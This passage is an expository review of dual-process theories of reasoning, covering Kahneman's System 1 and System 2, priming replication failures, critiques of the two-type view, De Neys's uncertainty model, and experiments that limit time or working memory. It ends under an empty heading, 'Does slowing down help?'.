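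Evans developed the 1975 account into his heuristic-analytic theory. In a first, unconscious stage, some features of a problem come to seem relevant. In a second stage, the person reasons about those features. An error can occur even if nothing goes wrong in the second stage, because a person who never considers the 7 won't choose it, however long they think about the A and the 3. In a 2006 revision, Evans proposed that deliberation can correct some errors but has a bias of its own. People tend to consider one possibility at a time and keep it if it seems good enough.

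### Automatic and controlled processing

Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin arrived at a similar division in 1977 by studying how people search for letters and digits on a screen. In some experiments, the targets always came from one set and the distractors from another, such as digits among letters. With practice, people found a digit almost as quickly among several letters as among a few. In other experiments, a character that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. Practice then helped much less, and each extra character slowed the search.

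Schneider and Shiffrin called the practiced kind of search automatic and the slower kind controlled. In a companion paper, they showed that an automatic process can be hard to suppress. They had people practice finding one set of letters among another for thousands of trials, then swapped the two sets. People did worse than they had as beginners, because their attention kept going to letters they were now supposed to ignore.

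Evans explains that psychologists in this tradition usually think of an automatic process as one that used to be controlled. An experienced driver, for instance, once had to think about every gear change. On this view, automatic processing is a product of learning and is not especially irrational or emotional. Deliberate thinking now can therefore change what comes to mind quickly later. Stanovich similarly suggests that people can adopt goals after reflection and then activate them so often that they become automatic.

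But some quick processes never start out as deliberate ones. Evans points to experiments in which people learn to control a complicated system without ever being able to state a rule for doing so. The psychologist Steven Sloman had another reason for thinking the distinction too narrow to explain reasoning. People sometimes feel a conflict between an intuition and a conscious argument, which a theory of how skills become automatic does not explain.

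### Sloman's two systems

In 1996, Sloman proposed that people have an associative system and a rule-based system, which work on a problem at the same time. The associative system relies on similarity and on which things have occurred together in the past. The rule-based system applies rules that a person can state and use in unfamiliar cases.

One of his main examples was a problem by Amos Tversky and Kahneman about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If T stands for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is a feminist", then

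P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T)

Since P(F given T) can't be more than 1, P(T and F) can't be more than P(T). If 10 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 9 of those 10 were feminists, the chance that Linda is a bank teller would be 1 percent, and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller would be 0.9 percent.

Sloman was interested in how the wrong answer keeps its appeal even for people who know this rule. He argued that a problem reveals two systems if it leads a person to believe two contradictory answers at once, a test he called Criterion S. His argument is close to Plato's about the stick that looks bent in water, and it has the same weakness, because a person can still feel that the description suits a feminist without holding a second belief. Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that two kinds of processing can conflict only when someone holds contradictory beliefs.

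### Attribute substitution

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) credits the names System 1 and System 2 to a 2000 paper by Stanovich and Richard West, although Stanovich had already used them in 1999. Stanovich and West wanted to explain why some people give the standard answers to test problems when most do not. Kahneman used the names for an idea already present in his earliest work with Tversky. In 1971, they found that researchers who knew statistics well had poor intuitions about it. When judging casually, these researchers paid far too little attention to sample size, even when choosing it for their own experiments.

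Kahneman and Frederick explained such errors by what they called attribute substitution. A person who has to judge something difficult judges something easier and gives that as the answer. Broken into steps, the process goes like this:

1. A person has to judge a target attribute that does not come readily to mind, such as the probability that a student is studying computer science.
2. A related attribute does come readily to mind, such as how closely the student resembles a typical computer scientist.
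3. The person translates this impression onto the scale of the original question, so that "very similar" becomes "very likely".
4. System 2 can accept the resulting answer, adjust it or reject it. Usually it accepts the answer with little checking.

The second step depends on what Kahneman calls accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. People who look at a set of lines can see roughly how long the average line is, but they have to work out the total length. Without trying, people also register similarity, surprise, and whether something is good or bad. Kahneman doesn't list probability among these impressions, and he thinks people represent uncertainty poorly in intuition. If so, questions about probability are especially open to substitution.

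Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper on prediction contains an early test of this idea. They described a graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent and orderly but with little sympathy for other people, and listed nine fields of study. One group estimated how many students were in each field. Another rated how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field, and a third ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. If people in the third group were judging similarity, their rankings should match the similarity ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.97, where 1 would be an exact match. The correlation between likelihood and estimated field size was −0.65, so the third group tended to judge Tom more likely to be in the fields the first group thought were smaller.

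These figures compare group averages, which can hide differences in how individuals reason, such as those among Beucler and colleagues' participants. Attribute substitution also fits some problems better than others. Similarity is clearly the easier attribute to judge in the Tom problem, but in the bat-and-ball problem the most likely substitution is treating "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1". That looks more like misreading a sentence than judging one quality in place of another.

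Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the bat and ball problem wrong. He concludes that they clearly answered without checking. But the wrong answers show only that no check succeeded. A student could have confirmed that 10 cents and $1.00 add up to $1.10 and stopped there, without testing the problem's other condition.

In this model, an error occurs only when the quick impression is misleading and System 2 fails to correct it. Kahneman writes that System 2 is involved in all explicit judgments, since it at least passively endorses them. He also expects many impressions to be good. A chess master sees the board differently from a novice because practice changes which moves come to mind, and experienced fire captains rarely need to compare options because usually only one occurs to them.

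In Kahneman's account, strong emotions and needs also make some thoughts more accessible and others less so. Someone who is very hungry will think readily of food and more slowly of reasons not to eat. Whether this leads to error depends on whether the accessible thoughts are relevant to the question.

One difficulty is that accessibility could explain almost any answer after the fact. Kahneman admits there is no general theory of what makes thoughts accessible and does not expect one soon. But he points out that psychologists can test particular claims. If a quality is hard to access, people should take longer to judge it, and their judgments should suffer more while they are also remembering a string of digits.

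### What Evans and Stanovich kept

By 2013, theorists had given the two systems so many features that critics could easily find cases where a process had some of a system's features but not others. Evans and Stanovich agreed with much of this criticism and conceded that they had added to the confusion by grouping different theories together. They responded by keeping only the features needed to define each type of process.

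Type 1 processing is autonomous (it runs on its own once triggered), while Type 2 processing needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking. For example, someone who wonders when they would get to work if they missed the 8:00 train has to imagine missing it, work out what would follow, and keep this separate from the fact that they are on the platform in time. Evans had emphasized the demand on working memory, while Stanovich had emphasized the ability to keep supposition and fact apart, which is closely related to skill at solving unfamiliar problems. They consider the two definitions compatible.

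Evans and Stanovich list "biased responses" and "normative responses" (answers that meet the standard) among the features that tend to accompany each type of processing but don't define it. So by their definition, a fast correct answer or a slow wrong one isn't evidence against the theory.

This makes the theory harder to refute with a single odd result, but it also makes the theory less informative about any particular error. The definition does imply that mental load is a better test than speed of which type of process someone is using. If people could solve problems that require hypothetical thinking just as well while their working memory was full, that would be strong evidence against Evans and Stanovich's theory.

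Their definition also makes Type 1 a very mixed category, since it includes any autonomous process that doesn't require working memory. Reading a word, flinching at a noise, following a stereotype and recognizing a chess position could all count as Type 1. This is why Stanovich has used the plural "autonomous set of systems". Evans had acknowledged in 2008 that skeptics might think the only firm foundation for all the dual-process theories was a single conscious working memory system "and everything else". Critics have gone further and questioned whether there are two types at all.

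### Serial and parallel designs

The models also differ in the order in which the two processes work and in how they combine.

| Model | Quick process | Slow process | How errors happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wason and Evans | Selects the cards named in the rule | Justifies the choice afterward | Matching decides the answer, whatever the person says about it |
| Schneider and Shiffrin | Carries out a practiced response | Directs attention step by step | A practiced response no longer suits the task |
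| Sloman | Answers by association | Answers by rules, at the same time | The associative answer wins |
| Kahneman and Frederick | Supplies an impression of an easier attribute | Monitors the answer and sometimes corrects it | A misleading impression passes a lax check |
| Evans and Stanovich | Supplies a default answer | Sometimes intervenes | Deliberation does not intervene, or intervenes badly |

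In a serial design, such as the default-interventionist account, deliberate reasoning begins only after a quick answer is available, and may not begin at all. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem and moves on has never started to work out the alternative. In Sloman's parallel design, both processes start together, so the same person has already begun to apply the rules of arithmetic, but the quick answer has overridden that reasoning or come first.

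Both designs predict more errors under a tight deadline, so a deadline alone can't show which is right. They differ more in what they predict about people who get a problem wrong. If rule-based reasoning starts immediately, these people should often show some sign of conflict, such as lower confidence. They should show no such sign if rule-based reasoning never starts, unless something other than deliberation can detect the conflict.

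A parallel mind would put effort into every question, even 2 + 2, while a serial mind saves that effort but needs some way to decide when to stop and think. Kahneman addresses this by having System 2 monitor constantly but lightly, which makes his model less strictly serial than it looks.

### *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and the replications

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* introduced millions of readers to the two systems in 2011. Part of its case for System 1 came from research on priming, in which something a person has just seen or done affects what they do next. Psychologists have long known that people recognize the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". The book's fourth chapter described much more surprising effects on behavior. In one experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, 30 students unscrambled sentences, and those whose sentences contained words associated with old age,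 such as "Florida" and "forgetful", then walked more slowly down a hallway, apparently without noticing that the words had a theme. Kahneman wrote of such findings that "disbelief is not an option".

The next year, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues reported failing to replicate the experiment. Kahneman wrote an open email to priming researchers warning of "a train wreck looming" and urging them to deal with the doubts about their field. More failures followed. The book had also described students who found cartoons funnier while holding a pencil in their mouths in a way that forced a smile. When 17 laboratories repeated that experiment, none found a significant effect, and neither did an analysis of their combined data.

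In *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017) estimated the statistical power of 31 original studies behind the chapter. Power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if the effect is real. The median was 57 percent, so about 18 of the studies should have found a significant effect, but all 31 did. If each study had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the probability of all 31 succeeding would be 0.57³¹, or about 1 in 37 million. Researchers had probably left their failures unpublished or tried different analyses until one worked.

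Selecting successful studies also makes their power look higher than it really was. To allow for this, Schimmack and colleagues subtract the gap between the success rate and the estimated power:

57 − (100 − 57) = 14

They call the result the Replicability Index and treat values below 50 as a warning that a finding may depend on chance. Of the 12 articles they examined, 11 scored below 50. The exception was an experiment in which people who nodded while testing headphones agreed more with what they heard than people who shook their heads. The index does not show which of the other findings are false, and an alternative estimate for the whole set had a margin of error that extended above 50 percent.

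Kahneman replied in the comments. He took no position on the statistical method or on individual studies, but he accepted the basic conclusions and wrote that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed. He now saw this as a warning sign, because small studies of a real effect should sometimes fail to find it. He also noted the irony that his first paper with Tversky, decades earlier, had been about researchers who trust small samples too much.

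Kahneman still thought that unnoticed cues could influence actions, because there was good evidence for each of the mechanisms this would require, but he no longer believed that the effects were as large and reliable as his chapter on priming suggested. Jeff Bowers, another psychologist, replied that priming by words people don't consciously see lasts only seconds, which makes it a poor explanation for longer changes in behavior. Sherman and Rivers (2021) defend the wider field in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, arguing that other priming effects are robust and that many of the disputed studies are not particularly social.

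The failed replications weaken the book's picture of System 1 as a hidden influence that can change how people walk, vote or give money. They do not affect the evidence from the bat-and-ball problem or from belief bias, where researchers count right and wrong answers to questions that people are consciously trying to solve. None of the models in the table depends on the claim that words about old age make students walk slowly. But the failures are a reason to be careful with any small experiment on the two systems, including those the book cites as evidence that self-control runs out with use, which have also been hard to replicate.

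Other findings in the book have held up much better. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues published the Many Labs project, which retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Two priming effects, one using images of money and the other an American flag, did not replicate, but anchoring replicated strongly, with effects generally larger than in the original research. For example, people who first read that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles gave lower estimates of it than people who read that it was less than 6,000 miles.

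The project also confirmed a framing effect first reported by Tversky and Kahneman, though at about half its original size. In their problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Most people choose the certain option. But when that option is described as 400 deaths, most people prefer the gamble.

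Replications show that these effects are real, but not that two systems produce them. Anchoring could occur because people start from the anchor and deliberately adjust, but not far enough, or because the anchor affects which facts come to mind. Kahneman attributes the framing effect to immediate emotional reactions in which saving people for certain is especially attractive and letting people die for certain is especially unpleasant. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the choices alone what people felt or how quickly they felt it.

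Kahneman also reports that people who compare the two versions almost always agree that they should choose the same program in both, so they accept consistency as a standard. But someone who sees only one version lacks the information that the comparison provides, and could think for an hour about the 400 deaths without noticing that 200 people would live.

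## Arguments over whether there are two kinds of thinking

Both sides accept that people answer some questions immediately and have to work at others. Critics of dual-process theories deny that this difference means there are two kinds of thinking. Some argue that the features theorists assign to each kind don't consistently occur together, and others that quick and slow judgments come from the same process. Some dual-process researchers also object that if only slow thinking can find the right answer, it is hard to explain how someone with a quick wrong answer would know to slow down.

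### Do the features come in two sets?

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh disputed the division of thinking into two types. They focused on four features that theorists often use to tell the types apart. A process is intentional if it needs a goal to start it, controllable if a person can stop or change it, conscious if the person is aware of it, and efficient if it takes little attention. On the usual account, Type 1 processing is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and Type 2 processing is the opposite on all four.

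Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and the two types cover only two of them. If the features were unrelated and each applied to half of all mental processes, only 12.5 percent of processes would fit either type, and the rest would be mixtures.

*Two Systems? and Summer Shut-Down*, a blog post by a literary scholar, quotes Melnikoff and Bargh's comparison with cars. A car can be a convertible or a hardtop, manual or automatic, gasoline or electric, foreign or domestic. Each division is real, but nobody concludes that there are only two types of car. The blogger replies that a single division can still be informative. Some features of cars also go together, so almost no electric cars have a manual gearbox, because an electric motor works well over a wide range of speeds. Some mental features could go together for similar reasons. Thinking that depends on working memory will often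 be slow because working memory is so limited.

*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay, collects several of Melnikoff and Bargh's mixed cases:

| Activity | Type 1 feature | Type 2 feature |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled typist writes a sentence | Unconscious | Intentional |
| Someone gradually learns a task without being able to state the rule | Unconscious | Inefficient |
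| Someone trying to solve the bat-and-ball problem thinks of 10 cents | Uncontrollable | Intentional |
| Someone judges that more words start with K than have K as their third letter | Uncontrollable | Intentional |

A proofreader could check the bat-and-ball problem for spelling mistakes without thinking of any price. The answer comes only to someone trying to solve the problem, so Melnikoff and Bargh call it intentional. But people who do try nearly always think of 10 cents first, and according to the essay no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents instead. People also wrongly judge that more words start with K than have K as their third letter, because words that start with K come to mind more easily. This judgment is hard to resist too, but only for someone trying to compare the two groups of words.

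These cases refute the claim that the features always occur together. They don't establish Melnikoff and Bargh's stronger view that the features are probably unrelated, just as a few tall children don't show that height is unrelated to age. To measure the correlation, researchers would need a fair sample of mental processes, and it isn't clear what counts as one process. A typist intends to write a sentence but may not intend each keystroke. Someone who thinks of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem intends to find an answer, but not that particular one. In both cases, the two features may belong to different parts of the activity. Melnikoff and Bargh themselves point out that each feature has several aspects, so a person can be conscious of a decision but not of what influenced it.

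Five dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, replied in a short letter, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the critique targeted an assumption that current theorists had already rejected. A dual-process theory can rest on a single division, they wrote, and doesn't need the other features to divide the same way. Stanovich and Toplak (2012) had made a similar complaint in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, saying that critics had mistaken long lists of descriptive terms for a theory in which all the properties must occur together.

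In their rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh quoted the letter writers' earlier work against them. Pennycook had written in 2015 that Type 1 processes are intuitive, fast, autonomous and high in capacity. A 2017 paper by De Neys and a coauthor described them as fast, autonomous, unconscious and independent of working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh also argued that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else can't be used to make predictions.

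Some of these quotations are more damaging than others. Evans and Stanovich had written that autonomous processes "tend" to be rapid, which is consistent with denying that they must be, but the 2017 description has no such qualification. The argument about predictions is harder to answer. If theorists define Type 2 thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the definition already implies that mental load should disrupt it. The theory becomes testable only when they add another claim, such as that the bat-and-ball problem requires Type 2 thinking or that such thinking usually takes longer. Evans and Stanovich do add claims like these, so they need some features to occur together, though not all of Melnikoff and Bargh's four.

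Dual-process theorists can no longer rely on sensitivity to logic, which once seemed to separate Type 2 processing from Type 1. *Emotion Beyond Bias* points out that some theorists now accept that some quick, autonomous intuitions follow logic. If Type 1 processing can also be sensitive to logic, the division between the types explains less about why people get a problem right or wrong.

### One process or two?

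Melnikoff and Bargh's argument doesn't settle how many kinds of process there are, but other critics think one is enough. Magda Osman wrote in 2004 that the evidence for dual theories "is consistent with single-system accounts" (quoted in Evans and Stanovich, 2013). Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul complained in 2009 that two-system theories were unclear and lacked sufficient evidence. Varga and Hamburger (2014), in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*, cite Osman for the view that the differences between the types are quantitative rather than qualitative. De Neys compares the two-process view to a car with two different engines, and the single-process view to a car with one engine that can run at different intensities.

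In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed a unified theory in which intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* summarizes this kind of theory. The rules include optimizing (looking for the best option) and satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough). The task and the person's memory and experience determine which rule applies. A trainee nurse, for instance, might work through a checklist with the rule to call a doctor if a child has a fever and a stiff neck. Ten years later, the same nurse might notice both signs at a glance, applying the same rule more quickly.

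A dual-process theorist can reply that two people may follow the same rule by different steps. De Neys gives the example of 3 × 10. An adult remembers that the answer is 30, whereas a child who is learning multiplication adds 10 and 10, keeps 20 in mind, and adds another 10. The rule "multiply the two numbers" describes what both do but leaves out the difference that interests dual-process theorists.

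In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation, which help show where this disagreement lies. The levels are the relation between inputs and outputs, the steps that turn one into the other, and the physical machinery that carries out the steps. A single set of rules might correctly predict people's answers while leaving open whether people reach them by one kind of step or two.

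*Old Wine in a New Bottle* also cites a brain-imaging experiment in which people judged emotional facial expressions, either intuitively or deliberately. Both conditions activated a common network rather than distinct ones. This overlap is weak evidence for a single process, because the same brain areas can take part in different processes. Judging a facial expression also differs from solving a conflict problem, in which a tempting answer competes with the correct one.

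*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* offers a possible compromise, concluding that Type 2 processing consists largely of Type 1 operations linked through working memory. Many adults can see almost at once that 10 × 24 is 240. To calculate 17 × 24, they must keep 240 in mind while they work out that 7 × 24 is 168, then add the two to get 408. Someone counting the letter "a" on a page likewise recognizes each one without effort but has to keep track of the total. If the essay is right, slow thinking uses many of the same parts as fast thinking but organizes them differently.

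It is hard to say what observation would show whether people think with one process or two. The effects of mental load are consistent with both views, because a single process could also have more trouble with demanding tasks when less capacity is available. A sudden change from fast to slow answers is also consistent with both, since a single process can change abruptly at a threshold.

A reversal, in which one group does worse than another on one task but better on a second, would be more useful. If a single quantity, such as the amount of deliberation, determines people's scores on two kinds of problem, and more of it never hurts, then the group with more of it should do at least as well on both. But people under a deadline might, for example, solve 50 percent of unfamiliar logic problems and 80 percent of problems from their own profession, while people with unlimited time who have missed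 a night's sleep solve 60 percent and 70 percent. No single quantity of this kind could produce both differences. The result would show only that at least two things matter, one of which might be carelessness in reading the questions, and not that there are exactly two types of processing or that working memory separates them.

De Neys argued in 2021 that empirical scientists should stop trying to settle whether there are two kinds of thinking. George Ainslie, in a commentary published with De Neys's 2023 article, thinks dual-process theory deserves more criticism than this. In his view, people learn mental shortcuts as they learn other behavior. A shortcut is useful because it reaches a goal sooner, but less useful if it fails more often. Speed and effort vary continuously, with no obvious point at which one kind of thinking ends and another begins. Ainslie adds that if distinct systems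 exist, there must be more than two, because the features attributed to each kind of thinking don't reliably occur together.

De Neys considers a related objection, that quick moral judgment and quick logical judgment may have nothing in common except their speed. He calls this a valid point but argues that a theory must still explain why people sometimes go beyond their first idea, whether there are two processes, one process or a separate pair for each subject area.

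### What starts deliberation?

It is easy to explain why people think again when someone else points out a mistake. In De Neys's example, a person hears that a new colleague is named Sue and expects a woman. When an officemate mentions that Sue is a man, the surprise prompts the person to think again. The bat-and-ball problem provides no such feedback. If only System 2 can work out 5 cents, what would make someone who has thought of 10 cents start using it?

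A common explanation of what activates System 2 is that it detects conflict between the quick answer and its own. De Neys objects that this is circular. In the bat-and-ball problem, System 2 can't detect that the quick answer, 10 cents, conflicts with the correct answer, 5 cents, until it has worked out the correct answer, and by then it is already running.

In Kahneman's version, System 2 monitors with little effort and works harder when it finds a problem. De Neys replies that this monitoring needs another answer to compare with 10 cents, the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. If a little effort is enough to find one, the correct answer doesn't require demanding thought, and nearly everyone should be able to reach it. If it isn't enough, System 2 has no comparison to show that 10 cents is wrong.

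This reply leaves out that checking an answer can be easier than finding the right one. Adding the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong, even though it doesn't give the right answer of 5 cents. A low-effort monitor could catch the error this way if it used the $1 difference.

Other theorists, including Evans in 2009, suggested that a third system compares the outputs of the first two. De Neys points out that the third system can't make the comparison until System 2 has produced its answer. The circularity therefore remains, even if the comparison itself takes no effort.

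In a parallel design, System 2 is always on. De Neys argues that this wastes effort on easy questions and creates a timing problem. If System 1 waits for System 2 before answering, people lose the advantage of quick thinking, but if it doesn't wait, they answer before they can know about the conflict. A late warning can still be useful when people can change their answers, as Frederick's participants sometimes did.

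The last proposal is that people never switch to deliberation on their own. They deliberate only when no quick answer comes to mind or when someone tells them to. De Neys considers this coherent. It explains why people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, but not how some people correct themselves without a prompt.

De Neys concludes that System 1 must make the decision to deliberate. In a 2012 passage quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Evans similarly compared Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that a rapid, preconscious process assembles for a particular problem. De Neys also thinks that System 1 must be able to produce the answer that theorists had thought only System 2 could produce. When System 1 produces two different answers, the conflict between them can start deliberation.

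The second conclusion needs more support. Someone might slow down because 10 cents doesn't feel quite right, or because the question sounds like a riddle, without 5 cents having come to mind. Such signals would often fail, which is consistent with how often people get the problem wrong. De Neys's argument shows that System 1 can't reliably detect a conflict with an answer it can't produce, but it doesn't rule out that people sometimes use less reliable signals. Whether correct answers come to mind quickly is an experimental question, and De Neys believes existing experiments show that they often do.

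### De Neys's model

In De Neys's own account, people have intuitions of different strengths. With the two trays of marbles, one intuition favors the large tray because it has more red marbles, and another favors the small tray because a larger share of its marbles are red. He thinks practice with fractions at school can make the second intuition automatic, though he admits there is little direct evidence that correct intuitions develop this way.

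Call the strengths of the two intuitions I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1. De Neys suggests that uncertainty could be

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Intuitions of similar strength produce high uncertainty. System 2 starts when U reaches a threshold and stops when U falls below it again. De Neys gives no value for the threshold, but with a threshold of 0.7 the model would work like this:

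| Strength of "large tray" | Strength of "small tray" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Chooses the large tray without deliberating |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Chooses the small tray without deliberating |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Deliberates because the only intuition is weak |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Deliberates because nothing comes to mind |

The person in the first row gets the problem wrong but feels some uncertainty. The model can therefore explain why people who give a biased answer may be less confident than usual yet not correct it. The third row shows a correct answer without any slow thinking.

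Deliberation can end because it changes the strengths. Suppose the person in the second row suppresses the idea of the large tray until its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Uncertainty is now 1 − |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.6, so the person stops deliberating and chooses the small tray. The same person might instead look for a reason to prefer the large tray and decide that nine chances are better than one. If that raises "large tray" to 0.95 and lowers "small tray" to 0.5, uncertainty falls to 0.55, and the person stops deliberating with the wrong answer. If the search for a reason fails and "large tray" drops only to 0.75 while "small tray" stays at 0.7, uncertainty rises to 0.95 and deliberation continues.

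De Neys expects that the formula is too simple. It gives two feeble intuitions of 0.1 the same uncertainty as two powerful ones of 0.9, although only the powerful ones may be worth thinking about. He suggests multiplying by both strengths:

U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

Now U is 0.01 for the weak pair of intuitions and 0.81 for the strong pair. But if only one intuition comes to mind, or none does, at least one strength is zero, so U is zero too. People would then never deliberate about an entirely unfamiliar question, even though De Neys thinks they have no choice but to deliberate then. He also suggests multiplying by how much each strength fluctuates, but then two equally strong intuitions that stayed perfectly steady would produce no uncertainty.

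A further difficulty arises when there are three intuitions. De Neys compares strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The spread around the average is the same, but the second case seems to call for more thought because the two strongest answers are tied. The gap between the two strongest intuitions would capture this better, though there has been little testing of such cases.

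In another commentary on the article, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi object that researchers had already studied much of what the model is meant to explain. A first answer comes with what they call a feeling of rightness, and the strength of this feeling predicts whether people deliberate. They also think that De Neys relies too much on relative strength and a "mysterious" threshold. Instructions, time pressure, knowledge, ability and anxiety all affect how long people think, and the model should explain how. People can also feel certain of a wrong answer, which may stop them from checking it.

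Ackerman and Morsanyi also object that a reasoner in De Neys's model who stayed uncertain would have to think forever. They prefer a model in which people lower their standards as time passes. Someone might want to be 90 percent sure after ten seconds but settle for 60 percent after a minute. People also have a time limit, after which they may say "I don't know" instead of giving an answer they don't trust. De Neys had mentioned that people stop when other tasks matter more, and that these competing demands might reduce uncertainty, but he left them out of his formula.

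De Neys describes the model as a verbal sketch rather than a finished computation, and cites work by Mike Oaksford and Simon Hall that could help fill it in. They considered a group of 995 men and 5 women and a description of one member who likes shopping. In their account, the mind represents the base rate as a range of possible probabilities, adjusts that range using the description, and samples from the result to reach a decision, all without deliberation. Their account shows how researchers could model a quick response to base rates, but it doesn't supply the strengths in De Neys's formula. Unless researchers can measure those strengths separately, they can account for almost any answer by choosing suitable numbers afterward.

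## Experiments that limit time or attention, or reward accuracy

If only deliberation can produce the right answer to a conflict problem, then people who can't deliberate should get it wrong. Psychologists can hinder System 2, though not switch it off, by setting a tight deadline or imposing a mental load. They can also encourage deliberation by telling people to think carefully or paying them to be correct.

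Lower accuracy under a deadline proves little by itself, because most tasks are harder in a hurry. Experimenters therefore compare conflict problems with no-conflict problems. For example, suppose a banana and a magazine cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2. The answer that comes to mind for the banana, 90 cents, is correct. People in a hurry should still get this right while doing worse on the bat-and-ball problem. If they do worse on both, they may not have had time to read the questions.

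If hardly anyone gets conflict problems right when time or attention is limited, correct answers probably need deliberation. But if half of people still get them right, some may be reaching the answer by intuition.

### Syllogisms under a deadline and under load

In 2005, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes tested belief bias with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the one about cigarettes. Some people answered under the usual conditions, and others had to answer within 10 seconds. As dual-process theorists had predicted, the hurried group gave substantially fewer logically correct answers and relied substantially more on whether the conclusion was believable.

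Ten seconds is not very short for this task, though. De Neys and Dieussaert (2005), in *Individual Differences in Rational Thinking Time*, gave eight syllogisms to 199 students with no time limit. The students averaged 13.3 seconds on conflict problems and 12.7 seconds on no-conflict problems. A 10-second limit on arguments like these would shorten a typical student's thinking by only a few seconds. With unlimited time, the students got about 65 percent of the conflict problems right and nearly 90 percent of the others.

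De Neys used mental load instead of a deadline in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006). He gave 308 students eight syllogisms from the same source. One conflict problem was "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore, whales can walk", which is valid but unbelievable. In one no-conflict problem, the premises were that all fruits can be eaten and that hamburgers can be eaten, and the conclusion was that hamburgers are fruits.

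One group of students just answered the questions. The others saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 0.85 seconds before each syllogism and had to reproduce it after answering. The light-load group had to remember three dots in a row, and the heavy-load group four scattered dots.

Heavy load had no detectable effect on no-conflict problems. On conflict problems, it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points among students with the best working memory, 16 points in the middle group and 22 points among those with the worst. The differences between these drops were small enough to be due to chance. But students with poor working memory clearly lost accuracy, so they had probably been deliberating too when they had no dots to remember.

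Each question had two possible answers, so if the dots had made students guess, their accuracy on the no-conflict problems would have fallen toward 50 percent. It stayed high, which suggests that their errors came from relying on their beliefs instead.

But load did not remove all the correct answers. Suppose that students under heavy load either judged by believability or guessed. Half their guesses would be wrong, so to get nearly 90 percent of no-conflict problems right, they could guess on only a little over 20 percent of them. If they guessed equally often on conflict problems, where believability always gives the wrong answer, they would get about 11 or 12 percent right. If the students started at about 65 percent, as in the 2005 experiment, and lost 17 points on average, they still got about 48 percent right. This is a rough comparison between two groups of students, but the gap is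 large. Either some people judged validity without much working memory, or remembering four dots left them enough working memory to reason.

### Asking for fast or slow answers

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested a wider range of biases on 1,706 people recruited online in the United States. Each person answered 12 questions, two for each of six biases. The questions included the Linda problem, a base-rate problem and a version of the two trays of marbles. Lawson and colleagues set no time limits. They told one group to give the first answer that came to mind and another to reflect deeply on each problem. A third group could win a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer to a randomly chosen question, on top of about $3 in pay. A control group could take as long as it liked.

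| Group | People | Typical time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer that comes to mind | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Control | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Bonus for accuracy | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Deep reflection | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

De Neys cites this experiment as showing that constraints on thinking lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 percent. But the 62 percent comes from people who were told to reflect, not from people thinking normally. The fast group scored only 6.7 points lower than the control group.

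The fast group still gave about 85 percent as many correct answers as the group that reflected. De Neys takes this as evidence that people can often reach the supposedly deliberate answer by intuition. Guessing probably doesn't explain the result, because 23 people who got every question wrong on three tests of reflection and numeracy averaged only 30 percent on the 12 problems. But 25 seconds is long enough for some people to read a problem and do a little arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that people can do fairly well when they try to answer quickly, but not that they can do so without deliberating.

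Stricter limits reduce this difficulty but can't remove it. De Neys acknowledges that no deadline or load guarantees that people have stopped deliberating, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much working memory deliberation needs. Whenever people solve a conflict problem under pressure, a defender of exclusivity can reply that the pressure was too weak, so he concludes that these experiments can weaken the case for exclusivity but never completely refute it. He also reports that tighter deadlines and heavier loads usually make little difference in experiments that ask for a fast answer and then a second one.

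### Does slowing down help?

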